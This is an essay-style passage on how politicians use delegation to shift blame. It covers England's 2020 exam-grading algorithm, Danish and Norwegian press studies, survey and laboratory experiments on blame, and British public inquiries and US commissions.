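In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19, including the A-levels that English universities rely on for admissions. Ofqual, England's independent qualifications regulator, had to find another way to award grades. Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), the record of a parliamentary debate, quotes evidence that Ofqual warned the Department for Education on 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible". On 31 March the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, nevertheless issued a direction asking Ofqual to mandate a method for calculating grades, as the chair of a House of Commons committee later recalled.

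Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject, as YorkMix's *Thousands of A-level results downgraded after exams cancelled* describes. Ofqual's model combined these judgements with data on each school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment. Except in small classes, the model calculated how many of each grade the school should receive and assigned them in rank order.

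In an invented chemistry class of 20, at a school where 30 per cent of recent students got an A or better, the model would give those grades to the first six students in the ranking. If the teachers had recommended nine, the other three would drop to a B, however good their work. A class with better earlier exam results than its predecessors could get more high grades, but an outstanding student at a school with weak past results could still lose a grade because of other people's results. In small classes, where past results are a poor guide, the model relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades. This tended to help private schools, which have more small classes.

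The model was meant to correct for teachers' generous estimates. Without moderation, the proportion of A and A* grades would have been 10 percentage points higher, according to *A levels 2020* (2020), a report in the education magazine Tes. A results-day statement published by FE News said that standardisation had avoided potentially significant grade inflation. Overall results still reached a record high, but the model lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades in England, or around 280,000 entries, and raised only about 2 per cent.

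At first the government defended the results, and in *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) the Department for Education denied that the model was unfair to disadvantaged pupils. At grade C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.4 percentage points for pupils of lower socio-economic status and 9.5 points for those in the middle, which the department considered broadly the same. The department also used consultation as cover, pointing out that several major teaching unions had publicly supported the model and that thousands of teachers had replied to the consultation. Students received their results on 13 August. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and gave students their teachers' grades, unless the model's grade was higher.

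### Whether the blame stayed with Ofqual

Ministers soon distanced themselves from the model. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Williamson told the Commons on 1 September that "Ofqual had put in place a system for arriving at grades" which people had believed to be fair and robust. By then Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned and Johnson had removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson kept his post for another year.

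If blame is measured by who lost their jobs, delegation protected the minister in 2020, though it had not in the exam dispute of 2002. Resignations are a crude measure, however, because a prime minister may have other reasons to keep a minister whose reputation is damaged.

In Parliament, the blame came back to Williamson. An opposition speaker in the September debate asked whether it was right to say that Ofqual had put the system in place, when it had acted on the Secretary of State's decision and he had been warned. Ofqual (2020) apologised for the distress it had caused, and according to Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, accepted that it had the final say in developing the algorithm. But Williamson had made the decision to use calculated grades, and his direction of 31 March was on record.

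Ofqual's early warning did not restrain the government because the public did not know about it. In a letter reported by Tes, the committee complained that Ofqual had concluded it was being asked to do something impossible, yet the chief regulator "did not use the opportunity to raise any alarm bells" when she gave evidence in June. Ofqual also did not say then that its model had a predictive accuracy of only 60 per cent. The committee published a report on 7 July warning that some schools might be treated unfairly, so ministers could not claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

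The reversal also weakened Williamson's case, because once the government had dropped the model in four days, it was hard to argue that the grades had been out of its hands. The base commissions gave nobody an easy way to change the outcome, so a member of Congress could truthfully say that no one could save an individual base from the list. They also kept the number of losers small, whereas nearly two in five grades went down on the same morning, in every part of England.

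Blaming the algorithm had one advantage over blaming Ofqual, which could defend itself by producing its correspondence and answering questions in committee. But someone must still have chosen the algorithm, and the same problem arises when judges rely on risk scores.

### Who gets the blame in newspapers

A single crisis cannot show whether delegation usually protects ministers. In *Forvaltningens organisering og mediernes placering af det politiske ansvar*, the Danish political scientist Peter Mortensen studied this question using newspaper coverage of DSB, Denmark's national railway company, which became an independent public enterprise with its own board in 1999. Student coders classified 5,140 articles from three national newspapers between 1995 and 2007 as positive, negative or neutral, and recorded who was mainly held responsible in each positive or negative article.

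Of the nearly 3,000 articles that assigned responsibility to someone, 64 per cent named DSB and only 6 per cent named the transport minister, which suggests that running trains through a separate organisation does protect the minister. The minister received a larger share of the blame for bad news (7.1 per cent) than of the credit for good news (2.5 per cent). Giving up credit to avoid blame may still be attractive to a minister, because negative articles outnumbered positive ones by more than two and a half to one.

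Making DSB independent did not measurably increase the minister's protection from blame. The minister's share of responsibility was 5.5 per cent before the reform and 6.6 per cent after it, a difference that is not statistically significant. If each article counts as an independent observation, samples of this size are consistent with a fall of, at most, slightly more than half a percentage point. Most of the protection seems to have existed when DSB was still part of the ministry's own administration.

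Timing mattered more. After 1999, the share of negative articles blaming the minister tended to be higher in quarters with more negative articles (a correlation of 0.21), while before the reform there was no significant relationship. DSB therefore drew blame away from the minister best when little was going wrong. The correlation is weak and might reflect changes in politics or journalism, but it fits the English exam crisis, in which intense coverage quickly reached the minister. A minister's experience may help too. Flemming Hansen, the longest-serving transport minister of the period, took the blame in just over 30 per cent of negative articles in his first 200 days and in about 10 per cent by the end of his time in office.

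The result was different in Norway, where the central state took over the hospitals from the counties in 2002 but ran them through separate health enterprises. Mortensen (2013), in *Public sector reform and blame avoidance effects*, analysed more than 1,200 newspaper articles on health care from before and after the reform. Newspapers blamed the central state less for the hospitals' problems, even though it now owned them. The fall was substantial and held when the statistical model was changed, but it came only after a delay. The Norwegian and Danish results may differ partly because the Norwegian reform created new organisations to blame, while Danish newspapers had been blaming DSB all along.

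Both studies compare one country before and after one reform, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the result. Newspapers are also an imperfect guide to what voters think, which survey experiments can test more directly. Other evidence is scarce because almost all evaluations of such reforms have measured performance, as Mortensen (2016) observes in *Agencification and Blame Shifting*.

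The people who receive delegated power can also push blame back up. Mortensen (2012), in *It's the Central Government's Fault*, coded nearly 500 public statements by elected regional officials defending unpopular cuts to health care. Their most common excuse was that central government was at fault, and regional leaders used it more than other elected members did. Likewise, when the private company Arriva won a contract to run trains in central Jutland in 2002, DSB's managers and the transport minister accused each other in the press of cheating and discrimination. An official who wants a body to take the blame has reason to prefer one that will not blame the official in return, which is harder to arrange when the body is independent.

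### Britain's attempt to take decisions back

In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that his government would abolish NHS England, the arm's-length body that had run the health service in England from day to day. The following month Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister, ordered departments to justify every such body they had. As Civil Service World reported, the government would presume that a body should close, merge or return its work to a department unless there was a compelling case for keeping it. McFadden said he wanted decisions of national importance to rest with "those who have been elected", in words quoted by the Stratford Herald's *Quangos could be forced to close or merge under Whitehall review*. ("Quango" is a common and usually unfriendly name for an arm's-length body.)

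The complaint that politicians use these bodies to avoid responsibility has support from inside and outside government. Lord Maude, a former Conservative minister who had tried to reduce their number, told a House of Commons committee that setting one up "can be a way of avoiding responsibility". He added that he was hostile to them and that someone who had created many would be better to ask. Dunton (2025) reports in *Ministers urged to get a grip on ‘opaque’ public bodies* that the think tank Reform found governments increasingly created public bodies to handle problems they considered too difficult for Whitehall. "Too difficult" could mean either that Whitehall lacked expertise or that ministers feared blame, so the finding does not settle why ministers created them.

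Long waits for treatment lose governments votes, so a minister concerned only with avoiding blame would have reason to keep NHS England. Abolishing it makes more sense if ministers expect to be blamed for the health service anyway. In the inequality above, a minister who keeps nearly all the blame gains almost nothing by delegating and also gives up control. The government has not abandoned delegation. In a Lords debate in May 2025 (Hansard, *Arms length bodies*, 2025), an opposition peer said that ministers had admitted to setting up 29 new bodies during the review.

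Defenders of arm's-length bodies say that many exist for good reasons. The Institute for Government's *Read Before Burning*, written during an earlier cull that proposed to close 192 bodies, pointed out that they regulate big business, protect the constitution, administer pensions and give independent expert advice. Some of this work requires independence from ministers. A regulator that has to rule against the government, for example, needs some protection from it. Elysia McCaffrey, chief executive of an organisation the government was abolishing, agreed with another witness at a House of Commons hearing that well-designed and properly monitored bodies can serve the public effectively.

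The savings are also doubtful. The minister in the Lords debate said that the previous government's reviews had saved £104 million, about 0.03 per cent of the £353 billion total budget for arm's-length bodies. She was criticising her predecessors, but the figure also suggests that new reviews may save little. Gill, who directs the Institute for Government's work on public bodies, called McFadden's approach "familiar – and flawed" because past culls had saved little and ministers had not felt more powerful when they managed more of the state in detail.

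A government may not need to close a body to make ministers responsible for it. Maude told the committee that far too few ministers understood how to control their arm's-length bodies, and Reform found that departments were unclear about what powers they had. Such ministers can be blamed for a body's failures without having known how to prevent them.

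## Whether delegation reduces voters' blame: the survey experiments

Researchers use survey experiments to test whether voters blame politicians less when someone else is in charge. They describe the same failure to everyone but vary one detail, such as who runs the service, and ask how much the politicians are to blame. Participants are assigned a version at random, so a clear difference between the groups' answers should come from that detail. The drawback is that participants are usually judging a failure in an imaginary place, with nothing at stake.

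### Broken roads in Normaltown

In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown, where elected local politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. Participants looked at three photographs of badly damaged roads, with the kind of defects that highway engineers class as immediately hazardous or rapidly worsening. They clearly saw a failure, rating the streets 8.6 out of 100 on average.

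Each participant then read information presented as coming from the local government's website. One group of 250 learned nothing about who managed the work. A second group read that politicians managed it day to day, a third that politicians had delegated it to a unit inside the local government, and a fourth that they had contracted it out to a private company. Everyone rated how much the politicians were to blame for several aspects of the service, including its budget, standards and organisation. The researchers averaged these answers on a scale from 0 (not at all to blame) to 100 (completely to blame).

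| Who managed the work | Mean blame of politicians | Difference from "politicians" (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 | −5.2 (−8.8 to −1.5) |
| Politicians | 80.6 | – |
| Unit inside local government | 76.4 | −4.2 (−7.8 to −0.5) |
| Private company | 77.9 | −2.7 (−6.3 to +0.9) |

(The interval for the private company follows from the published test statistics.)

People blamed politicians most when they knew the politicians were managing the roads themselves. Delegating to an internal unit reduced blame by 4.2 points, but blame was still a point higher than in the group given no information, a difference well within chance. Delegation therefore removed most of the extra blame that came from visible involvement, but gave no protection compared with saying nothing. James and colleagues suggest that any mention of how a council organises its services may prompt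 people to think about who is at fault.

How useful delegation is to a politician then depends on what voters would otherwise believe. Most people know little about how public services work, so it is more realistic to compare delegation with giving voters no information about who runs the service. But some people look for an explanation after something goes wrong, and a resident who looked up a pothole online would usually read about a unit within the local authority. When the researchers checked the websites of 20 English local authorities, 16 described delegation within the authority, two described delegation to a private contractor, one described an active role for politicians, and one gave no information.

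The protection was also small. The reduction of 4.2 points was a fifth of a standard deviation, and differences between the four groups accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Politicians who delegated to an internal unit kept about 95 per cent of the blame they would have received for managing the work themselves. At that rate, the legislator in the earlier example, with 10 units of credit and 8 of blame at stake, would benefit from delegating only if she kept more than 96 per cent of the credit. This calculation crudely assumes that each point on the survey scale does a politician the same harm, but she has little to gain on any reasonable conversion.

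### Private contractors and internal units

James and colleagues conclude that English politicians can reduce blame by delegating to their own managers but not by hiring a private firm. In a 2014 conference abstract for the study, *Contracting out Public Service Delivery and Citizens' Blame of Politicians*, they had predicted that an outside contract would shift more responsibility than an internal one. They attribute the result to many English people's dislike of private involvement in public services. In a 2012 poll, 40 per cent of respondents were concerned about private companies taking part, compared with 27 per cent for charities and voluntary organisations. Voters may therefore blame politicians for choosing a firm at all, which would be a partial case of blame reversion.

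This explanation may be unnecessary. The internal unit's reduction in blame was statistically significant and the private company's was not, but the 1.5-point difference between the two was not significant either. The results are consistent with the private company giving no protection, but also with it giving more than the internal unit. With 250 people in each group and answers this varied, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of around 5 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a reduction of 2.7 points as reliably would have taken roughly 930 people in each group.

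Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, both in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. The effects of shifting blame were typically weaker in the two East Asian societies, which the researchers had expected because of cultural differences. A true reduction of three or four points from contracting would fit both studies, since the original experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

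In an American survey experiment, *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, Marvel and Girth (2015) tested whether people blame politicians differently for a poor service when a private contractor rather than a public agency provides it. They also varied the length of the accountability chain, the number of links between the politicians and whoever does the work. They expected both features to affect how much control people thought politicians had, and so how much people blamed them, but found only mixed support for this theory.

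It is therefore hard to say which kind of organisation a politician should prefer if she cares only about avoiding blame. There is reasonable evidence that putting somebody else in charge of a service reduces blame a little, compared with visibly running it herself. There is much weaker evidence that the choice between a firm and a department affects blame.

### Blaming the managers without excusing the mayor

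In Normaltown, participants scored only the politicians. They might also have blamed the road managers, and a politician who hopes for cover needs to know whether that blame replaces the blame for her or adds to it.

Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,277 people in Germany. Participants read part of an annual report from an imaginary town of about 20,000 inhabitants. A randomly chosen half read that residents' satisfaction with clean streets had fallen from 95 to 80 per cent in a year, and the others read that it had risen from 80 to 95 per cent. They then all rated on a seven-point scale how responsible the mayor and the service unit were, and whether each should be held to account for the decline or rewarded for the improvement.

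When satisfaction fell, people rated the unit's responsibility at 4.73 and the mayor's at 4.19. When it rose, the ratings were 4.75 and 4.33. On average, people saw the unit as more responsible, but they didn't think its existence excused the mayor. Agreement that the mayor should be held to account for the decline averaged 4.31, just above the middle of the scale, compared with 4.79 for the unit.

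A regression in the same study gives more direct evidence on whether blaming the unit protects the mayor. Each extra point of responsibility given to the unit went with 0.15 points more agreement that the mayor should be held to account, even among people who held the mayor equally responsible. If people were dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, those who blamed the unit more should have been more lenient towards the mayor. Respondents may have reasoned that a mayor answers for the people she supervises. But the researchers did not assign these opinions at random, and people who tend to agree with any survey statement would produce the same pattern.

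Albrecht and colleagues also found that people were more willing to hold the mayor to account for bad results than to reward her for good ones. Agreement that she should be rewarded averaged only 3.51. If that is true of voters generally, a mayor who delegates gives up little, because she would have received little credit anyway. But part of the gap may come from the wording, since "held to account" can mean just having to answer questions, which is easier to agree to than a reward.

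Albrecht and colleagues randomly varied whether the news was good or bad, but the service unit appeared in both versions. There was no comparison group in which the mayor ran the street cleaning herself, so the results show how people divide responsibility when the work is delegated, but not how much blame delegation removes.

### From stated blame to votes

James and colleagues think that even a modest fall in blame could help politicians at elections. Earlier research had found that people complain or vote in protest only when they are very dissatisfied, so a small reduction in blame from a high level might keep some of them below that point. Other researchers had found that parties in charge of English local authorities lose votes when services perform badly. These findings make the argument plausible, but they don't show that a drop of 4.2 points changes any votes. If people act only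 above some level of dissatisfaction, a fall from 81 to 76 matters only for those close to that level.

Real voters also know which party is in power. James and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Kuo (2008) in which people who learned officials' party affiliations tended to blame those from the opposing party for failures after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. If party loyalty affects blame like this, it could easily outweigh the effect of a brief description of who manages the roads. Voters also judge many things at once in an election, so someone who blames a council entirely for its potholes may still prefer it to the alternative.

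Some researchers have avoided the problem by asking people to choose between parties. Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, a working paper on bank supervision, which eurozone governments partly handed to the European Union after the banking crisis of 2010–12. In the summer of 2024, 1,724 adults in Germany compared pairs of imaginary parties standing for the federal parliament. The researchers randomly varied several features, including whether the party was in government, what had recently happened to the banks, and how far the EU rather than the national government supervised them. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate the effect of each feature separately.

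A taxpayer-funded bank rescue reduced support for governing parties by 12 to 18 per cent. The loss was larger when the EU dominated supervision, although Sadeh and colleagues had predicted that it would be smaller when the EU had more authority. They found no group that punished the government less because of the EU's role, whether they divided participants by sex, region, education, social class or political leaning. People who knew that Germany's bank regulator was independent of the government were no more forgiving than those who did not.

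EU supervision especially hurt left-wing and Eurosceptic governments. Left-wing governments lost 20 to 23 per cent of the vote, and Eurosceptic governments could lose more than half. These figures need more caution than the main result, because researchers who compare many subgroups are likely to find some large differences by chance.

Sadeh and colleagues chose Germany because they thought blame-shifting was unlikely to work there, so a positive result would have been strong evidence for other countries. A negative result is less informative for the same reason, since delegation might still protect governments in places where people are more willing to blame Brussels. But the German experiment does show that a more distant and more independent body does not always give better cover.

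Participants were still choosing between invented parties, and each party in a pair was supposedly standing in a different election, so their answers are closer to political preferences than to votes. They are still better evidence about elections than a blame score is, and in this case they show that delegating hurt the party that did it.

### Handing over an unfair choice

Delegating street maintenance means handing over the execution of a policy, but a minister who asks an outside body to decide which hospital to close hands over a choice that will hurt someone. People may judge the two differently. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested the second kind of delegation in a laboratory, where they could pay participants according to their actions.

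Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could divide them fairly, giving everyone five, or unfairly, giving nine each to A and player B and one each to the two receivers. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to choose between the same two options. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The researchers used these deductions to measure how far receivers held each player responsible.

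When A chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating reduced A's punishment by about 70 per cent, even though A gained just as much from the unfair split.

Players seem to have delegated largely for this reason. In a version of the game without punishment, 17 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could punish. Delegating also earned A players more, an average of 5.93 points against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Over ten rounds, receivers did not become any harsher towards A players who delegated, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

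Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. An observer starts with an estimate of how likely the unfair outcome is, and each player who makes it more likely bears responsibility in proportion to the increase he causes. If receivers had correctly guessed how people would behave, they would have expected an unfair split in about 39 per cent of groups. A's delegation raised the chance only to 40 per cent, because two in five of the B players who received the choice were unfair. B's unfair choice then raised it to 100 per cent. By this measure, A bears about 2 per cent of the responsibility and B the rest.

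Receivers punished A more than the measure predicted, with about a quarter of the points they took from the two players coming from A. Still, it predicted punishment across the different versions of the game better than measures based on how unequal the result was or how unkind each player had been. It did less well when A could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. A die cannot be responsible for anything, so by this measure A should have borne the full punishment. But using the die reduced A's punishment. Receivers took 2.98 points from an A player whose die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from one who chose it directly.

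Differences between the two situations probably explain much of the contrast with Normaltown. In the laboratory, receivers knew for certain that B had chosen freely and profited from the choice. Player A had no duty to supervise B and had promised the receivers nothing. An elected politician asks for responsibility, can replace whoever runs the service, and usually controls the budget. The Normaltown participants all knew that politicians paid for the roads, and the blame score covered the budget as well as the work. Laboratory punishment may therefore be a poor guide to how voters treat governments, even if it is a good guide to how strangers treat each other.

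### Passing the buck in public

In the experiments on roads and banks, participants learned who was in charge from a neutral description, and no politician made excuses. Real politicians usually have to point out the delegation themselves. Survey experiments by Miller and Reeves suggest that doing so can cost them support. In *Judging the blame game*, Nowlan (2025) also studies how citizens react when someone shifts the blame, in this case for public services.

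These findings are compatible with the evidence that delegation can reduce blame. A voter may hold a mayor less responsible for roads that someone else manages, and also think less of a mayor who points this out. A mayor who explains the delegation may therefore look as though she is avoiding responsibility, but many voters will never learn about it if she stays silent. She would do best if a journalist or an official website explained it for her, as sixteen of the twenty websites that James and colleagues checked did.

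Having someone else deliver bad news does not spare the decision-maker from blame either. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott ran a similar game in which the decision-maker always chose how to divide money, but either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients the result. Recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson for unfair divisions.

### Asking for advice is not delegating

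These studies are often cited together as evidence that officials can pass blame to others, but officials can delegate quite different things. A council that hires a firm to mend its roads has delegated delivery but still decides how much to spend and what standard to expect. When Congress let a commission settle the list of military bases to close, it delegated most of the decision. A minister who asks a panel of experts whether to close schools, and then closes them, has taken advice but delegated neither the delivery nor the decision.

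James and colleagues, Walker and colleagues, and Marvel and Girth tested the delegation of delivery, while Bartling and Fischbacher tested the delegation of a decision. Bank supervision involves some of both, because a supervisor applies rules and also decides how strictly to treat a particular bank. None of these experiments tested advice. Bartling and Fischbacher mention management consultants as a possible example of blame-shifting and note that consultants do not make decisions, but their game has no adviser. Experiments on scientific advice during the pandemic come closer to testing the effect of advice on blame.

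Advice may give weaker cover than delegation because an official who takes advice still makes the final decision, so critics can say that she could have refused. The laboratory game gives some indirect evidence that being able to prevent an unfair outcome matters. Receivers took more points from an A player who had delegated to an unfair B (1.31) than from a B player who had been given no say in A's unfair choice (0.75). Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the A player could have guaranteed a fair split but chose not to. An official who keeps the decision could have prevented the harm even more directly.

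Advice also carries the risk of a recorded objection, whereas a politician who has handed over the whole decision has no recommendation to overrule.

On the other hand, an adviser might take much of the blame if people apply Bartling and Fischbacher's measure to advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters think a plan has a 40 per cent chance of going ahead. A respected adviser's endorsement raises the chance to 70 per cent, and the minister's decision to adopt the plan raises it to 100. Each has added 30 points, so they share the responsibility equally. But if voters know that the minister had already made up her mind, and put the chance at 95 per cent both before and after the endorsement, the adviser has added nothing and bears no responsibility. On this reasoning, advice sought purely for cover shifts blame only if voters believe it might have changed the minister's decision.

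Testing this would require an experiment in which the same official always makes the final decision and the same plan always fails. One group of participants would read that the official had asked nobody for advice, a second that an adviser had endorsed the plan, and a third that she had overruled an adviser's objection. In the model of cover described earlier, the fall in blame from the first group to the second would measure the saving *s*, and the rise from the first to the third would measure the penalty *r*. A fourth group would read that the adviser endorsed the plan after the official had already chosen it. Their responses would show whether voters give any credit for an endorsement that could not have changed her mind.

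## Public inquiries appointed after failures

After a disaster or scandal, a minister can no longer deflect blame by delegating, but she can still appoint a public inquiry. In Britain this is usually a temporary body, formally outside government, that investigates past events in public, often under a judge. It may later criticise the minister who appointed it. Most inquiries also make recommendations, so a government that only wanted help with a crisis may receive unwelcome advice.

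### What ministers hope to gain

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) lists the advantages that scholars attribute to inquiries. Appointing one looks decisive and takes the matter out of everyday political argument. It gives the government time, during which anger may cool, an election may pass or the responsible minister may move to another post. It suggests that ministers share the public's concern and so are not to blame. It can also block other investigations, because legal rules and conventions limit what parliamentary committees and the press can do during an inquiry. Ministers can answer awkward questions by saying that it would be wrong to comment before the inquiry reports.

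The inquiry's report may also benefit the government. The legal scholar Gavin Drewry argued in 1975 that politicians borrow the authority of judges, whom the public sees as neutral. If a judge clears the government, that should be more persuasive than the government's own denials. But a judge's criticism should also do more damage than an opponent's. Roy Hattersley, a former Labour minister, observed that serious people take little notice when politicians abuse each other, but would take notice if a judge exposed the government as rotten.

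Ministers have some control over an inquiry. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that, under the law on statutory inquiries, a minister can dismiss the chair, restrict public access and withhold material from publication. The witness said ministers had not used these powers to interfere, though the possibility remained a concern.

### When ministers say yes

Ministers refuse most requests for a public inquiry. Democratic Audit's *If there is a public inquiry into Covid-19* (2020) cites a count of 664 events that led to calls for an inquiry in the 20 years to 2003. Only 44 of them (6.6 per cent) were given one. The bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, which killed 270 people, was not given a public inquiry.

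Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, used British data from this period to study how ministers decide whether to appoint an inquiry. He searched national newspapers for calls for inquiries, then compared the issues that led to an inquiry with a random sample of the 620 that did not. Coders recorded who was blamed for each issue, on a scale that began with "remote" targets such as private companies and local authorities. He concluded that short-term blame avoidance, the amount of press coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision.

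Press coverage is weak evidence of motive, because a minister who sincerely wanted to restore public confidence would also respond to the most prominent failures. The influence of blame and popularity is harder to explain innocently.

A short time horizon would help to explain why ministers risk appointing an inquiry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister would lose 10 units of support now by refusing an inquiry, while appointing one brings an even chance of a report that loses her 30 units in three years. The expected loss from the report is 15 units, so she would refuse if she were sure to be in office then. If she has only a 40 per cent chance of still being in office, her expected loss falls to 6 units and she should agree.

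Sulitzeanu-Kenan left out inquiries into events under a previous government of another party, because they let a government claim credit rather than avoid blame. A City AM column, *Labour is weaponising public inquries*, accuses the present British government of preferring such easy cases. It contrasts the government's willingness to re-examine the 1989 murder of the Belfast solicitor Patrick Finucane with its slowness over the Southport stabbings of July 2024, which happened after it took office. The government agreed to the Southport inquiry only after the killer's conviction in January 2025. The contrast fits the theory, but a government might also wait for a trial to finish to avoid prejudicing it.

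### Whether an appointment reduces blame or coverage

In a 2006 paper, Sulitzeanu-Kenan reported two online experiments with 474 people in Britain. Everyone read an invented news story about a harmful drug called Nerpo. He based the story on the withdrawal of an arthritis drug in 1982. The health minister in the story had supported the drug's approval. In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate all aspects of the affair.

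Appointing an inquiry made no measurable difference to how responsible participants thought the minister was (*p* = 0.95). Across both groups, the average responsibility rating on a ten-point scale was 6.05 for the minister, 7.11 for the health department and 8.05 for the drug-safety agency. Participants blamed the agency most whether or not there was an inquiry.

This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. After Sulitzeanu-Kenan dropped people who got simple facts about the story wrong, roughly 100 remained in each group. That gave him only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of delegating road repairs in Normaltown, relative to the spread of answers. The comparison group also read nothing about an inquiry, but a real minister facing loud demands for one must either agree or be seen to refuse. Appointing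 an inquiry might therefore spare the minister extra blame for refusing, a benefit the experiment did not measure.

British politicians often say that governments appoint inquiries to kick problems "into the long grass", where people will forget them. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) tested this claim on 40 events between 1984 and 2003, 18 of which led to an inquiry. It counted articles about each event in two broadsheet newspapers over four consecutive fortnights. Coverage fell steeply with or without an inquiry, and the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

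Sulitzeanu-Kenan also suggested why so many people believe the long-grass claim. Events that lead to inquiries tend to start with more coverage, and heavily covered events lose more of it in the first few weeks. Observers see the headlines disappear soon after an appointment and credit the inquiry. His first analysis seemed to support the claim, but the effect vanished once he chose comparison events with heavier early coverage. Even then, the inquiry events started with more coverage, an average of 56 articles against 36, which should have made their coverage fall faster, so the absence of a clear difference is more convincing.

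However, eight weeks is short compared with an inquiry that may last for years. A minister may care less about the number of articles than about whether she has to answer the questions in them. An inquiry could give her a reason to stay silent even if it did not reduce coverage.

### A judge who cleared the government

The second experiment tested whether people trust an inquiry's verdict. Participants read the same drug story, then a favourable or critical verdict on the health department. The verdict came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician's speech. The health minister gave the favourable speech and the leader of the opposition gave the critical one. The speeches otherwise used the same wording as the inquiry's report.

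| Verdict on the department | Credibility of a politician's speech | Credibility of an inquiry report |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.85 | 4.13 |
| Critical | 3.77 | 6.22 |

Criticism gained about 2.5 points in credibility when it came from an inquiry, while praise gained only 0.3. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility", because people judged the inquiry by whether they accepted its conclusion. Under the earlier model of cover, a judge's endorsement therefore does little to protect the minister. People held the authorities more responsible after a critical verdict than after a favourable one (7.69 against 6.97), but an inquiry's verdict did not have a significantly larger effect than a politician's.

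Participants also thought the critical verdict was more accurate, whoever gave it. They may have distrusted the judge's favourable report because the story made the department look guilty. If the story had shown officials behaving well, participants might have believed a judge who cleared them.

The Hutton Inquiry suggests that the pattern extends beyond one fictional story. In July 2003 Tony Blair's government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a scientist who had advised the Ministry of Defence. Kelly had been caught up in a dispute between the government and the BBC over the case for war in Iraq. While Hutton was taking evidence, lawyers and politicians praised the inquiry as a model for others. Hutton alarmed ministers by refusing to show them drafts, so Blair might have only hours to respond to a damaging report.

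The report, published in January 2004, was broadly favourable to the government. In a YouGov poll at the end of that month, 55 per cent of respondents considered it a whitewash and 26 per cent thought it judicious and balanced. Voting intentions barely moved, and the balance of opinion on whether Blair had lied improved by only three points, to minus 45. The report also did not settle the larger argument, since 54 per cent wanted a judicial inquiry into the war itself and 32 per cent did not.

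Hutton therefore gave the government the finding it would have wanted, but very little relief. Before he reported, his reputation for independence helped the government, as the theory of borrowed authority predicts. Most of the public stopped trusting his independence when they disliked the result. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2020), in *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, draws a similar distinction from the wider research, finding that independence makes an inquiry legitimate while it is investigating, but that people judge it by its findings once it reports.

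He suggests that a government may gain a pause by offering its critics the prospect of an authoritative report in their favour. Rivals, journalists and victims accept the delay because they expect to be proved right, and the government has gained the time even if they are not. This could explain why politicians still appoint inquiries, although in his own study of press coverage he found no sign of such a pause in the first eight weeks.

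### Commissions that changed policy

The American political scientist Jordan Tama disputes the view that such bodies mainly help politicians shift responsibility. He studies "blue-ribbon" commissions, which are temporary panels of prominent people, usually from both parties. Not all of them investigate failures, and some report before one happens. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) recalls that a commission on national security warned in January 2001 of a likely direct attack on American soil within 25 years. The news media barely reported the warning, and the new administration of George W. Bush largely ignored it. The September 11 attacks came eight months later.

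In *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argues that a crisis creates demand for reform but does not settle which reform to adopt, and that a commission both parties trust can provide a proposal they can agree on. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2012) expects panels to have more effect on policy after a crisis, when the executive branch sets them up, and when they have a narrow mandate. His *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) supports the argument with an original database, case studies and more than 200 interviews. Dahl, who had shared the usual doubts about commissions, was "at least partly convinced" (*H-Diplo Roundtable Reviews*, 2012).

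The commission on the September 11 attacks shows how such a panel can constrain a reluctant government. The Bush administration at first resisted an independent investigation, but the president signed a law creating one in November 2002. The commission reported in July 2004, during an election campaign, and recommended putting a single director in charge of the intelligence agencies. In December Bush signed a law creating the post. He had not sought the commission for cover, so the case only partly fits the pattern of leaders constrained by advice they sought for that purpose. But once he had accepted an independent panel with members from both parties, he could not easily dismiss its main proposal as partisan.

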